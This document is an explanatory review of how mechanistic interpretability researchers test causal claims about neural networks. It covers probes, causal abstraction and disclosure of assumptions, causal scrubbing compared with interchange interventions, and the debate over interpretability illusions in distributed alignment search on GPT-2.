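Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

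### From reading a property to changing it

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its letters into a pond. They adopt a philosophical account in which an activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, affects behaviour in a task-relevant way, and can misrepresent the feature. Probing provides evidence only for the first condition.

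The best direction for reading a property can be a bad guide to changing it. In *Probes*, a lecture from Stanford's CS 221M, a professor fits a classifier that uses students' average grades and the number of assignments they hand in to predict who will pass the final exam. The classifier separates past students well, but it is bad advice, because following it literally would mean raising grades while having students hand in fewer assignments.

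In a short talk in December 2023, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) gave researchers the same recipe as the tutorials and added some "hot takes". Geiger argued that everything in mechanistic interpretability fits within causal abstraction, and that probes, visualisations and certain methods that score the importance of inputs will not identify the mechanisms researchers are looking for. Geiger also said the field needed benchmarks to define success and measure progress towards it.

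*Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (2023), an early version of the theory, argues that exact access to a network's activations lets researchers hold their claims to "the highest standard of rigorous falsification". But exact measurement doesn't supply the right hypothesis, and visualisation led Olah's group to the curve detectors. Geiger's remark about visualisations is sound as a claim about confirming a mechanism, but much less so as a claim about finding one.

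By 2026 researchers had built some shared benchmarks, but Geiger still listed evaluation among the main lessons in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of slides for CS 221M. Geiger also called the design of the swaps essential for uncovering complex algorithms.

### Potts on theory and exploration

Potts (2025) takes a more relaxed view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay published in August 2025 and written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. Potts answers several kinds of critic, including some who say that AI is an engineering field at an early stage, so gathering evidence messily is a better use of money and time than stopping to work out deeper theories. Potts replies that AI urgently needs scientific theories, and compares doing without them to structural engineers saying that they don't need models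 of wind shear. Potts thinks that a new theory may deserve doubt, but that doubting theory in general is a bad long-term bet.

Yet Potts wants the field to stay "creative" and "chaotic", and likes that theoretical work goes on "alongside wild exploratory experiments". Potts counts free-form analysis guided by intuition as interpretability, and credits it with finding the causes of the extreme flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nobody has publicly reported a circuit for that behaviour. Potts asks for more theory in the field as a whole, so many individual studies could still begin without any. The essay gives no rule for deciding when an exploratory result justifies a causal description.

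### Matching the claim to the evidence

Two position papers from 2026 try to supply such rules. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- **Association.** If certain activations predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
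- **Intervention.** If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. The researcher may not yet call it *the* refusal mechanism or expect the effect to hold for new attacks.
- **Counterfactual.** The researcher may ask what change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it answered. A correct answer covers that prompt and not others.

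Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply this to circuits: a patching experiment may show that some components are enough to change a behaviour, but not that they are necessary or that no other components could have the same effect.

The ladder fits neural networks a little awkwardly. Counterfactual claims in medicine are hard to check because a doctor can't give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a change, so claims about a single prompt are fairly easy to test. It is harder to test whether a mechanism is necessary, unique or general.

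Joshi and colleagues also compared the language of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. They assigned words such as "correlates with" to the lowest level, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" to the highest. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. The average rate of these mismatches was highest in circuit discovery papers, at 64%, but they can also occur in causal abstraction research. The coding rules place DAS at the level of intervention, so a claim from a DAS study that a model "computes" a variable would count as a mismatch.

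The exact figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding under human supervision, and when other language models repeated it, they agreed only moderately on how strong the wording was. The coding also treated hedged claims such as "may encode" as unhedged. Joshi and colleagues consider 47–54% the robust range, but when Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, it found mismatches in only 41.9% of claims. They say the result concerns wording and is not evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. It does show that readers can't reliably infer from verbs like "encodes" what a researcher tested.

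### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, make a more formal request. They ask researchers to disclose their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for a result to support a causal conclusion. In a patching study, for example, the circuit must include every route by which the network produces the behaviour, the patches must not activate a normally inactive route, and the chosen score must capture the behaviour. A high faithfulness score doesn't prove that these conditions hold.

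Lin and Liu borrow their remedy from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state what the claim depends on. They propose five steps:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, work out how the results would change if it failed, or say what finding would count against it.
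5. Discuss what would happen to the conclusions if the main assumptions were false.

To show the need for this, Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including those of Wang and colleagues on indirect objects and Wu and colleagues on Alpaca. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions, and three did so partially. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, and one person coded them.

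They then had two people code 30 papers using only titles, abstracts and publication details. Again the coders found no dedicated section, which Lin and Liu treat as their firmest result. But those records wouldn't show a section in the body of a paper, so the larger audit adds almost no evidence on that point. The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. When another coder went over the same records, agreement on whether papers disclosed their assumptions was barely better than chance.

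The smaller audit is also harsh on some of the papers it covers. Lin and Liu found no test that could have refuted the claims of Wang and colleagues or of Wu and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues' completeness tests exposed missing parts of their circuit, and the backup heads they found are the kind of dormant route that Lin and Liu worry about. Wu and colleagues checked their alignments on new prompts and against a randomly initialised network. Neither team listed its assumptions under a heading, but both tested some of the important ones. The audit is better evidence that papers leave assumptions implicit than that researchers fail to examine them.

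Lin and Liu recognise that a required section could become boilerplate, and they ask reviewers to distinguish real tests from box-ticking. An assumption is harder to fake when it comes with a test, so their fourth step probably matters more than the numbered list.

### Hypotheses that nobody can specify in advance

The circuits guides' answer to this advice is that researchers can't write down a hypothesis that has not occurred to them. Some academics accept this point in their teaching. The Bau Lab, which runs the Northeastern course, lists "you need to know what to look for" as a limitation of direct interventions in its *Tutorial* on auxiliary models, and recommends trained probes and masks as more exploratory. But a researcher has to choose a concept before training a probe to detect it, so researchers can use probes to explore where a concept is in the network, but not which concepts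 the network has.

The reply is strongest against the tutorials. Their networks add numbers or compare pairs of objects, and the definitions of such tasks practically supply the algorithm. Potts says in the screencast that the causal model that explained a network for reading handwritten digits was "more or less a description of the task". Nobody had a comparable description of how Claude plans a rhyme. Wu's guide tells researchers to propose a new hypothesis when the old one fails, but it doesn't say where to get one.

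The reply is a much weaker objection to the 2026 demands. Lin and Liu's steps apply to a finished paper, and by that stage the researchers have a hypothesis, however they arrived at it. Lin and Liu answer the criticism that formal disclosure is premature by saying that they want researchers to state only what their own interventions already assume. Joshi and colleagues accept that evidence which may not generalise "might suffice for exploration", but set a higher standard for claims that people will rely on for safety.

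Nanda and colleagues take a pragmatic approach, judging interpretability by its success on practical test tasks. Joshi and colleagues are less accepting of this approach, objecting that success on a test task is informative only if whatever produced it will also work outside the test. They cite probes on sparse autoencoder features that failed on new kinds of data. Trying the method on new data is a reasonable answer to that objection, and Nanda already favours this in his own advice.

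So the two bodies of advice disagree much more about how to spend the early months of a project than about what a published claim needs. The table compares the causal abstraction tutorials and the 2026 position papers with the guides by Olah, Jermyn and Nanda.

| | Academic advice | Circuits guides |
|---|---|---|
| When to state the hypothesis | Before the first swap, as a causal model, with revisions if it fails | After exploration, but before the tests meant to confirm it |
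| What counts as evidence | Outputs that match the hypothesis under intervention | Detailed structure, interventions and predictions that hold on new data |
| Role of numbers | Central from the start, as IIA or selectivity | Suspect while exploring, necessary once there is a definite claim |
| Baselines to include | Control tasks, random rotations or networks, and swaps that exclude rival variables | Simple rival explanations, ordinary prompting, and the method with parts removed |
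| Error most feared | Calling something a mechanism when the evidence shows only a correlation or one sufficient cause | Measuring the wrong thing precisely because the right hypothesis never came up |

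## How does causal scrubbing differ from interchange interventions?

The circuits community has its own formal test, which Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Redwood objected that interpretability researchers judged explanations by ad hoc methods that required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the network. It wanted a procedure that would mechanically derive a test from any precisely stated hypothesis.

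Redwood's causal scrubbing procedure is close to the interchange interventions of Geiger's group. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, write that the two groups developed their ideas mostly independently, though a member of the Redwood team later commented that they had known Geiger's work well before they published, considered it importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. The causal scrubbing post cites the study of indirect objects by Wang and colleagues as a strong influence.

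### Which swaps a hypothesis allows

In causal scrubbing, a hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph *H* that interprets it, and a correspondence that pairs each node of *H* with a node of the network. The researcher doesn't have to specify how to translate activations into values. For the adding network, pairing *S* = *x* + *y* with the activation *A* is enough.

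The hypothesis then allows two kinds of swap. If *A* represents *x* + *y*, a researcher should be able to replace its activation with the one from any other input that has the same *x* + *y*. If an activation has no role in the hypothesis, a researcher should be able to replace it with its value on any input. *H* only determines which inputs count as equivalent. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives a simple example: if a node detects whether the input is even, replacing its activation with the one from a different even input should leave the output unchanged.

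Redwood's team always took replacement activations from real inputs. Zeros and averages can be values the network never produces, and they remove variation that later components may depend on.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can in a single run. It picks a reference input, starts at the output and works backwards. In the adding network, with (1,2,3) as the reference, one run might go like this:

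1. Under *H*, the output depends on *S* and *z*. The program draws one input with the same *S*, (0,3,8), and another with the same *z*, (7,5,3).
2. To compute *A* for (0,3,8), it needs an *x* of 0 and a *y* of 3. It takes them from two more inputs, (0,9,1) and (4,3,2).
3. If *A* also receives *z*, that connection has no role in *H*, so the program takes this *z* from a random input, (6,2,5).
4. The network computes *A* from *x* = 0, *y* = 3 and *z* = 5, and the later layers combine the result with *z* = 3.

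If the hypothesis is right, the answer is still 6, although the numbers came from four different inputs and none of them was the reference.

In causal scrubbing, a component that feeds several later ones gets a separate set of inputs for each route. This has the same effect as expanding the network's graph into a tree, with one branch for every path from input to output. Suppose component *C* reads from the input and from component *B*, and the output reads from both *B* and *C*. If a researcher patches *B* and *C* in the ordinary way, the output depends on at most two inputs. In the tree, *B* has one copy for *C* and another for the output, so the output can depend on three inputs.

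After many runs, the program compares averages. Redwood usually measured the model's loss, which is a penalty for wrong or badly calibrated predictions, and put it on a scale:

loss recovered = (*L*_random − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_random − *L*_model)

*L*_model is the original model's average loss, *L*_scrubbed is the average loss after the swaps, and *L*_random is the average loss when the model's outputs are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged.

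### Balanced parentheses

Redwood tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced, like "(()())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The team had already worked out by hand an informal explanation in which three attention heads pass the important information to the output. In this explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and the third checks that the nesting depth never falls below zero. The explanation also covered how the heads get the information they need.

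| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads compute | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The score falls because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. Under the full hypothesis, a single run mixes up to 51 inputs. Redwood Research concluded that the claims were reasonably accurate but missed some pathways or got some features slightly wrong.

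The 72% figure is hard to interpret. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, on a scale where the untouched model has a loss of 0.0003 and shuffled outputs have a loss of 4.30. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of "balanced" would give a loss of about 0.57. The scrubbed model did worse than that because it was very confident when it was wrong. Its accuracy was 82%, still better than the 74% achieved by always answering "unbalanced". A few months after publication, one author wrote that their biggest regret about the research was having thought they knew how to interpret such numbers.

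The method was more clearly useful for comparing versions of a hypothesis. In a two-layer language model, Redwood tested the standard hypothesis that an induction head attends to positions whose previous token matches the current one, and it recovered only 35% of the loss. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information flow through the first layer, and treat three first-layer heads as a special case. The revised version recovered 86%.

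### The two tests on one sum

An interchange intervention changes the value of *S* and therefore the predicted answer, while a scrubbing swap keeps both the same. With (1,2,3) as the base, an interchange intervention might take *A* from (4,5,6), which changes the predicted answer to 12. A scrubbing swap might take *A* from (0,3,8), whose first two numbers also add up to 3, so the predicted answer stays at 6.

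| What later layers take from *A* | Interchange, source (4,5,6): *H* predicts 12 | Scrubbing swap, source (0,3,8): *H* predicts 6 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 6 |
| *x* only | 9 | 5 |
| *y* only | 9 | 7 |
| The finished sum | 15 | 11 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

The last row shows why scrubbing needs its second kind of swap. If later layers don't use *A*, the answer stays at 6 whatever replaces it. The network must then get *x* + *y* by some other route, which has no role in *H*. The full algorithm replaces the values along that route with values from random inputs, which makes the answer wrong.

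Causal scrubbing also restricts the choice of inputs. The second input must match the first exactly on the variable in question, whereas an interchange intervention can use any two inputs. In the adding network, *S* is 0 only when *x* and *y* are both 0, so there is no different pair to swap in. Matches are much harder to find in ordinary text. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317, followed by a particular surname, which perhaps one document on the web would fit. Continuous variables cause the same problem because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value.

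Because *H* only sorts inputs into groups, scrubbing can't distinguish hypotheses that sort them the same way. Scheurer and colleagues showed this in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) with a pair of small graphs, which *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) analyses further. One graph computes 1/*x*₀ as a step towards its answer, and the other, the hypothesis, uses *x*₀ itself. Any two inputs with the same *x*₀ have the same reciprocal, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. This seems a small fault. Each reciprocal corresponds to exactly one *x*₀, so causal abstraction would also treat the two graphs as equivalent.

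In their 2025 article, Geiger and colleagues make the more serious point that scrubbing never intervenes on *H*, so it can't establish that interventions on the network correspond to interventions on *H*. Scrubbing doesn't fit their general account of circuit analysis, partly because it swaps activations inside the proposed circuit as well as outside it. But they can still describe it with the same three-variable model of an input, an output and a switch. On that reading, a good score shows that the behaviour survives many swaps, but not that *A* plays the role of *S*.

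### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

Jenner and colleagues asked which wrong hypotheses each method would fail to reject. They first compared interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) with full abstraction. The full consistency condition compares every variable of *H* with the network after each intervention, but IIA compares only the outputs, because comparing the other variables requires an explicit translation from activations to values. An IIA of 100% proves abstraction if *H* has a single intermediate variable, as Geiger's group had shown, but not if *H* has more than one.

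Suppose a researcher adds a variable *P* to *H* that records whether *S* is odd. The researcher pairs *P* with a component *B* and draws an arrow from *P* to the output, but the output's rule doesn't use *P*. In the network, *B* has the same value for every input and affects nothing. Every interchange intervention produces the predicted answer, so IIA is 100%. But no translation can turn the one value of *B* into both "odd" and "even", so *H* is not an abstraction of the network. Scrubbing misses the error too, because swapping *B* never changes the answer. Jenner and colleagues say *H* can contain "hallucinated circuits" of this kind as long as they never affect the output. A preference for simpler hypotheses might exclude them, but Jenner and colleagues don't know whether that would solve the problem completely.

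Unlike the other methods, causal scrubbing can give a perfect score to a hypothesis that explains nothing. A hypothesis could have a node for every node in the network, each storing everything it receives. Every detail of the input would then matter, so no two different inputs would be equivalent and scrubbing couldn't swap anything. The network's behaviour would be unchanged, and the hypothesis would score 100%. Interchange interventions expose such a hypothesis because they require *H* to produce an answer, and storing the inputs doesn't compute their sum. A scrubbing score therefore means little unless the reader also knows how much the hypothesis rules out. Redwood's procedure accounts for this by starting with broad claims and tracking the score as they become more specific.

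Averaging causes another problem. Scheurer and colleagues first ran a test in which scrubbing did well. They built a graph that adds four digits in a particular order, and wrote 24 hypotheses about the order. The correct one had an error of zero, and the others scored worse the more steps they got wrong. They then built a graph that adds up a list of numbers and mistakenly adds 2 to the result, so its error is always 2. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1. A false hypothesis says that this last number doesn't matter, which allows the program to replace it at random:

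| Last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −1 | The same | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The problem is visible in individual runs, which Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking. IIA doesn't have this weakness, because it checks each answer separately. Redwood used averages because some of what a network does is noise, and a test that compared every output would require the researcher to explain the noise as well.

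The early papers from Geiger's group had a different weakness because they intervened on only one variable of *H* at a time. In a counterexample from Jenner and colleagues, a network has five identical components that each check whether a number lies between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority answer. The false hypothesis is that two components check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the answer is yes if at least four of them output yes. Changing one component never flips the network's answer or the one the hypothesis predicts, so the two agree whenever only one component is swapped.

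Swapping three components at once reveals the error. With a base input of 7, we can take the outputs of both "at least 5" components from a run on 18, and the output of one "at most 10" component from a run on 1. Under the hypothesis, all three should still output yes, but in the network they all output no, which changes the majority. Scrubbing routinely makes such combined swaps. If the inputs 1, 7 and 18 are equally common, it lowers the average share of yes answers from 33% to 23%. Later versions of interchange interventions also change several variables at once, and they reject the hypothesis too.

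### What the tree costs and what it adds

According to Jenner and colleagues, causal scrubbing is stricter than all the other methods they compare only in that it copies the graph into a tree. This lets it mix more inputs than ordinary patching can, so a hypothesis that would otherwise have passed may fail on the resulting activations.

Causal scrubbing's computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. If each component reads from the input and from all earlier components, and the output reads from everything, then *k* components give 2^*k* paths. Twenty components give more than a million. A single interchange intervention takes time proportional to the size of the graph. There are also exponentially many possible interventions, but researchers sample a small number and hope that it is enough. They could likewise trace only a random part of the tree in causal scrubbing,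 but Jenner and colleagues don't know whether the test would keep its extra strictness.

The first commenter on their post, who had worked with causal scrubbing, disputes the word "stricter" and sees the tree as a way to state richer hypotheses. With a separate copy for each route, a researcher can claim that one head in the first layer matters only to one particular head in the second. Replacing the first head's output everywhere can't test that claim. The commenter also sees no reason to privilege the network's ordinary layout, and says that scrubbing encourages researchers to redraw the graph, for instance by splitting a head's output into several parts.

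A reply accepts this for the tree but cautions against redrawing the graph in general, because if researchers may replace it with any other that gives the same outputs, their hypotheses stop being precise claims about the original computation. This concern seems right, since an arbitrary rewrite need not keep any of the original network's paths, whereas the tree keeps them all.

### Is the strictest test the best one?

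Bereska and Gavves's review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, ranks the methods from full causal abstraction, the strictest, to causal scrubbing, the most permissive. The counterexamples don't fit that ranking. Scrubbing passes the hypothesis that stores everything, which the other methods reject, but its tree should also make it reject some hypotheses that they pass. The only clear ordering Jenner and colleagues found is that a hypothesis that is a full causal abstraction also passes the interchange test and a third test, Jenner's own, which checks each step of the computation separately. They call the rest of their conclusion probable because they had not written out counterexamples for every other pair of methods.

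Jenner and colleagues doubt that it is wise to demand that a hypothesis pass every test. Stricter criteria make acceptable explanations harder to find, and often larger, because they have to cover more of the network. Researchers hope that such explanations hold up better on new kinds of input, but nobody knows how much better.

The right choice of test also depends on the purpose. Testing what happens when activations change makes sense for someone who plans to edit them. An alarm for abnormal behaviour needs an explanation that fails on abnormal inputs, and too strict a test could force that explanation to include the mechanism the alarm should detect. If a network averages two identical copies of a circuit, interchange interventions and scrubbing both require the explanation to include both copies, while an explanation with only one often passes Jenner's step-by-step test. The second copy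 may not matter to a researcher who only wants to explain the network's behaviour on real inputs.

Commenting on Redwood's post, Nanda worried that scrubbing "sets the bar too high for something being a legit circuit". A comment on Scheurer and colleagues' post answers this objection by treating scrubbing as a way to compute one of the hypothesis's predictions. False hypotheses can make true predictions, so passing proves little. Failing is more informative, because it shows that a hypothesis implying the swaps were harmless is wrong somewhere. This is a good defence of the test, but it doesn't settle how wrong a hypothesis is if it scores 72%, or whether a partly wrong explanation is still useful.

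### Use since 2022

Redwood Research expected causal scrubbing to become a big part of its interpretability work, but within months the team had left the field, partly because of the method's results. Co-author Buck Shlegeris later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that these had little influence on anyone else. Shlegeris suggested that few people built on the method because it is moderately annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad. Shlegeris now thinks that very faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach, and would rather judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on practical tasks. Another commenter thought this verdict slightly too harsh. They had applied causal scrubbing to the published explanation of how a small network learned modular addition, and the explanation held up quite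 well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles.

Those successes were on toy models, and by 2024 Nanda was telling readers that they could basically skip the full procedure. A simpler method, path patching, remains common, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* treats it as part of standard circuit discovery. Scrubbing reduces to path patching when a hypothesis specifies only which paths matter, and not what they compute.

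Surveys still feature the full method prominently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it with interchange interventions as one of two popular ways to check causal claims. Recent experimental papers may cite it without running it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) credits it with raising the standard of evidence but uses its own tests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with nearly all their weights set to zero, so that a circuit for closing quotation marks needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections. They discuss causal scrubbing in an appendix and concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by its standard. For their main results, they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation, one of the substitutes that Redwood had argued against.

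## Can a formal causal test accept a false explanation?

A formal causal test can accept a false explanation even when the score is perfect. The 2023 comparison of causal scrubbing with related tests included false hypotheses with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, but only in invented examples. The problem also arises in trained networks with distributed alignment search (DAS), because DAS searches for a direction in activation space that gives the right answers when activations along it are swapped between inputs, and the network may not normally use that direction.

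### A swap that takes the wrong route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call such a result an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a network that copies its input *x* to its output through three neurons:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

The third neuron carries *x* to the output. The first also holds *x* but is disconnected, since nothing reads it. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is zero for every input.

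Suppose a researcher claims that a direction *v*, of length 1, carries *x*. To test this, the researcher replaces the base vector's component along *v* with the source's and leaves everything else alone:

*h*\* = *h*_b + [(*h*_s − *h*_b) · *v*] *v*

Let *v* be (1,1,0)/√2, an equal mix of the first two neurons. With a base input of −1 and a source input of 1, the vectors are (−1,0,−1) and (1,0,1). The swap adds (1,1,0) to the base vector, which gives (0,1,−1). The output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, as if the input had been 1. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the claim gets an IIA of 100%. Yet the only neuron that carries *x* to the output in a normal run, the third, still holds −1 after the swap.

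A swap works only if the direction's value differs between the two inputs and changing that value affects the output. Here the difference comes from the first neuron and the effect from the second, so swapping either neuron alone would do nothing.

Language models have room for many such combinations. Each block of 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small writes to a vector of only 768 numbers, so the neurons' activations can change along at least 2,304 dimensions, three-quarters of the total, without affecting anything that follows.

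### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in the task of predicting an indirect object. In the circuit Wang and colleagues found, some attention heads signal which of the two names came first, and the name mover heads use this signal to attend to the right name. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction for the signal in the running sum after the ninth layer, which all later components read, and another in the ninth layer's block of neurons, which had seemed to contribute little to the task.

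They then swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much the right name's lead over the wrong one fell:

reduction = 1 − (lead after the swap) / (lead before the swap)

A value above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher than the correct one on average. The test prompts used names, objects, places and sentence templates that had not appeared in training.

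| What they swapped | Reduction in the lead | Share of predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the neurons in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole running sum | 123.6% | 54.8% |

DAS found a believable carrier of the signal in the running sum but a doubtful one in the neurons. The direction in the neurons removed almost half the lead, but most of this effect depended on activations that nothing downstream can read, and swapping all the neurons slightly increased the lead. The direction in the running sum kept most of its effect without the part that the name movers' queries can't read. It also closely matched the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive,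 with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Makelov and colleagues then drew random weights for a block of neurons, trained a direction on its activations, and added the change produced by each swap to the real block's output. This reduced the lead even more than the direction in the real neurons did. The random block has learned nothing about names, but it receives the position signal from the running sum, so its activations differ between the two prompts. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the block's place in the network more than what the block computes. They expect to find such a direction in most blocks between two components that communicate a feature.

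A second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along a single direction in a block of neurons could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, and swapping the whole block hardly changed the answer. The paper also shows that edits made with the fact-editing method ROME are approximately equivalent to interventions of this kind in layers 20 to 35. This explains why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it, which had been puzzling.

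Makelov and colleagues admit that the neurons might contain two real signals that normally cancel, in which case the swap would reveal one by changing it without the other. They find this unlikely, because nearly exact cancellation would have to be common, and the effect also appears in a random block. They also point out that the three-neuron example depends on the choice of coordinates, since after a suitable rotation the "illusory" direction plays the role of the third neuron. Their argument therefore depends on treating a network's components, such as heads and blocks of neurons, as meaningful units. They recommend running DAS on the running sum, where no earlier component can bypass the intervention, and using other methods to check the role of any direction it finds.

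### The reply from the developers of DAS

Two months later, several developers of DAS responded with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They reject the word "illusion" and think the directions reflect how networks distribute information. The exchange was friendly; Geiger had helped write parts of the first paper, and Makelov and colleagues commented on a draft of the reply.

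Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, swapping the third neuron's value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly gives an output of 5. That neuron's direction, (0,0,1), splits into a disconnected part, (0,−0.4,0.8), and a connected part, (0,0.4,0.2). When they swap only the connected part, the output rises from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so the test would count the one direction that everybody accepts as an illusion.

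This result depends on the length of the connected part. The swap formula assumes a direction of length 1, and the connected part is shorter. If the researcher first rescales it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. (A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the gap larger, but in this network it closes the gap.) The illusory direction also passes after rescaling, because the network has a single output and all directions that affect it have the same rescaled connected part. The example therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's neurons write to 768 dimensions, so directions there can have different connected parts even after rescaling.

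The objection to the measurements is stronger. Wu and colleagues concluded that the method had failed to find any relevant structure because only 4.2% of predictions flipped, while GPT-2 gets about 92% of the prompts right and DAS had reached about 85% on Alpaca even in hard tests. Measuring the reduction in the lead can also make small changes look large. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead shrinks by about half although the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several heads contribute to the position signal, so changing one component may not flip an answer, but changing three that each remove half the lead would do so reliably.

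Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts, in which each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. This design can only support a high-level model that returns the source's answer, and the direction would probably fail on other facts. They say they wouldn't endorse such a design. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of DAS, but the link to ROME doesn't depend on the directions generalising.

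When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the name task, they got similar numbers, with an IIA of 70% for the running sum after the ninth layer and 4% for the neurons. They also found that the signal was spread across attention heads. The output of the ninth layer's attention reached about 48%, but no single head scored above zero, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%.

Both groups therefore accept the direction in the running sum and agree that a swap in the neurons rarely changes the answer. They disagree about what a partial effect in the neurons means. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues think the intervention created the effect. The experiment with random weights is good evidence for the second view, and the main text of the reply doesn't discuss it. In mid-2024, Nanda's *An Extremely Opinionated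 Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* still described finding subspaces by gradient descent as potentially "sketchy", especially outside the running sum.

### Activations the network never produces

According to the reply, interchange interventions stay within the range of activations that real inputs produce. This is true when a researcher swaps a whole vector, but a swap along one direction combines parts of two vectors, and the result may match no input. In the three-neuron network, every vector that an input produces has the form (*x*, 0, *x*), so no input produces (0, 1, −1).

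*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a circle of radius *r*. If a researcher combines the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point, the new point is √2*r* from the centre, outside the circle. Enough swaps will produce points outside the natural region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates being swapped.

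Grant and colleagues then measured the effect in three common methods: shifting activations by the average difference between two groups of inputs, reconstructing them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and using Boundless DAS to swap them. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural activations were from each other. Some experiments probably move activations much further. Grant and colleagues mention that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15 in their study of Claude.

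An experiment can leave the natural range without being misleading. Swapping only the third neuron in the example above gives (−1,0,1), which no input produces either. But the mismatch is in the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, and the third neuron supplies the whole output of 1, as it would in a normal run. After the swap along the illusory direction, the output is again 1, but the second neuron supplies 2 and the third supplies −1. This difference is harmless if the claim is only about the output, but misleading if the claim is about which neuron carries *x*. Grant and colleagues likewise say that the harm depends on the claim. They call a departure pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, or if it changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't detect. For example, an edit could give the expected answer on the test prompts but change what the model does in another context.

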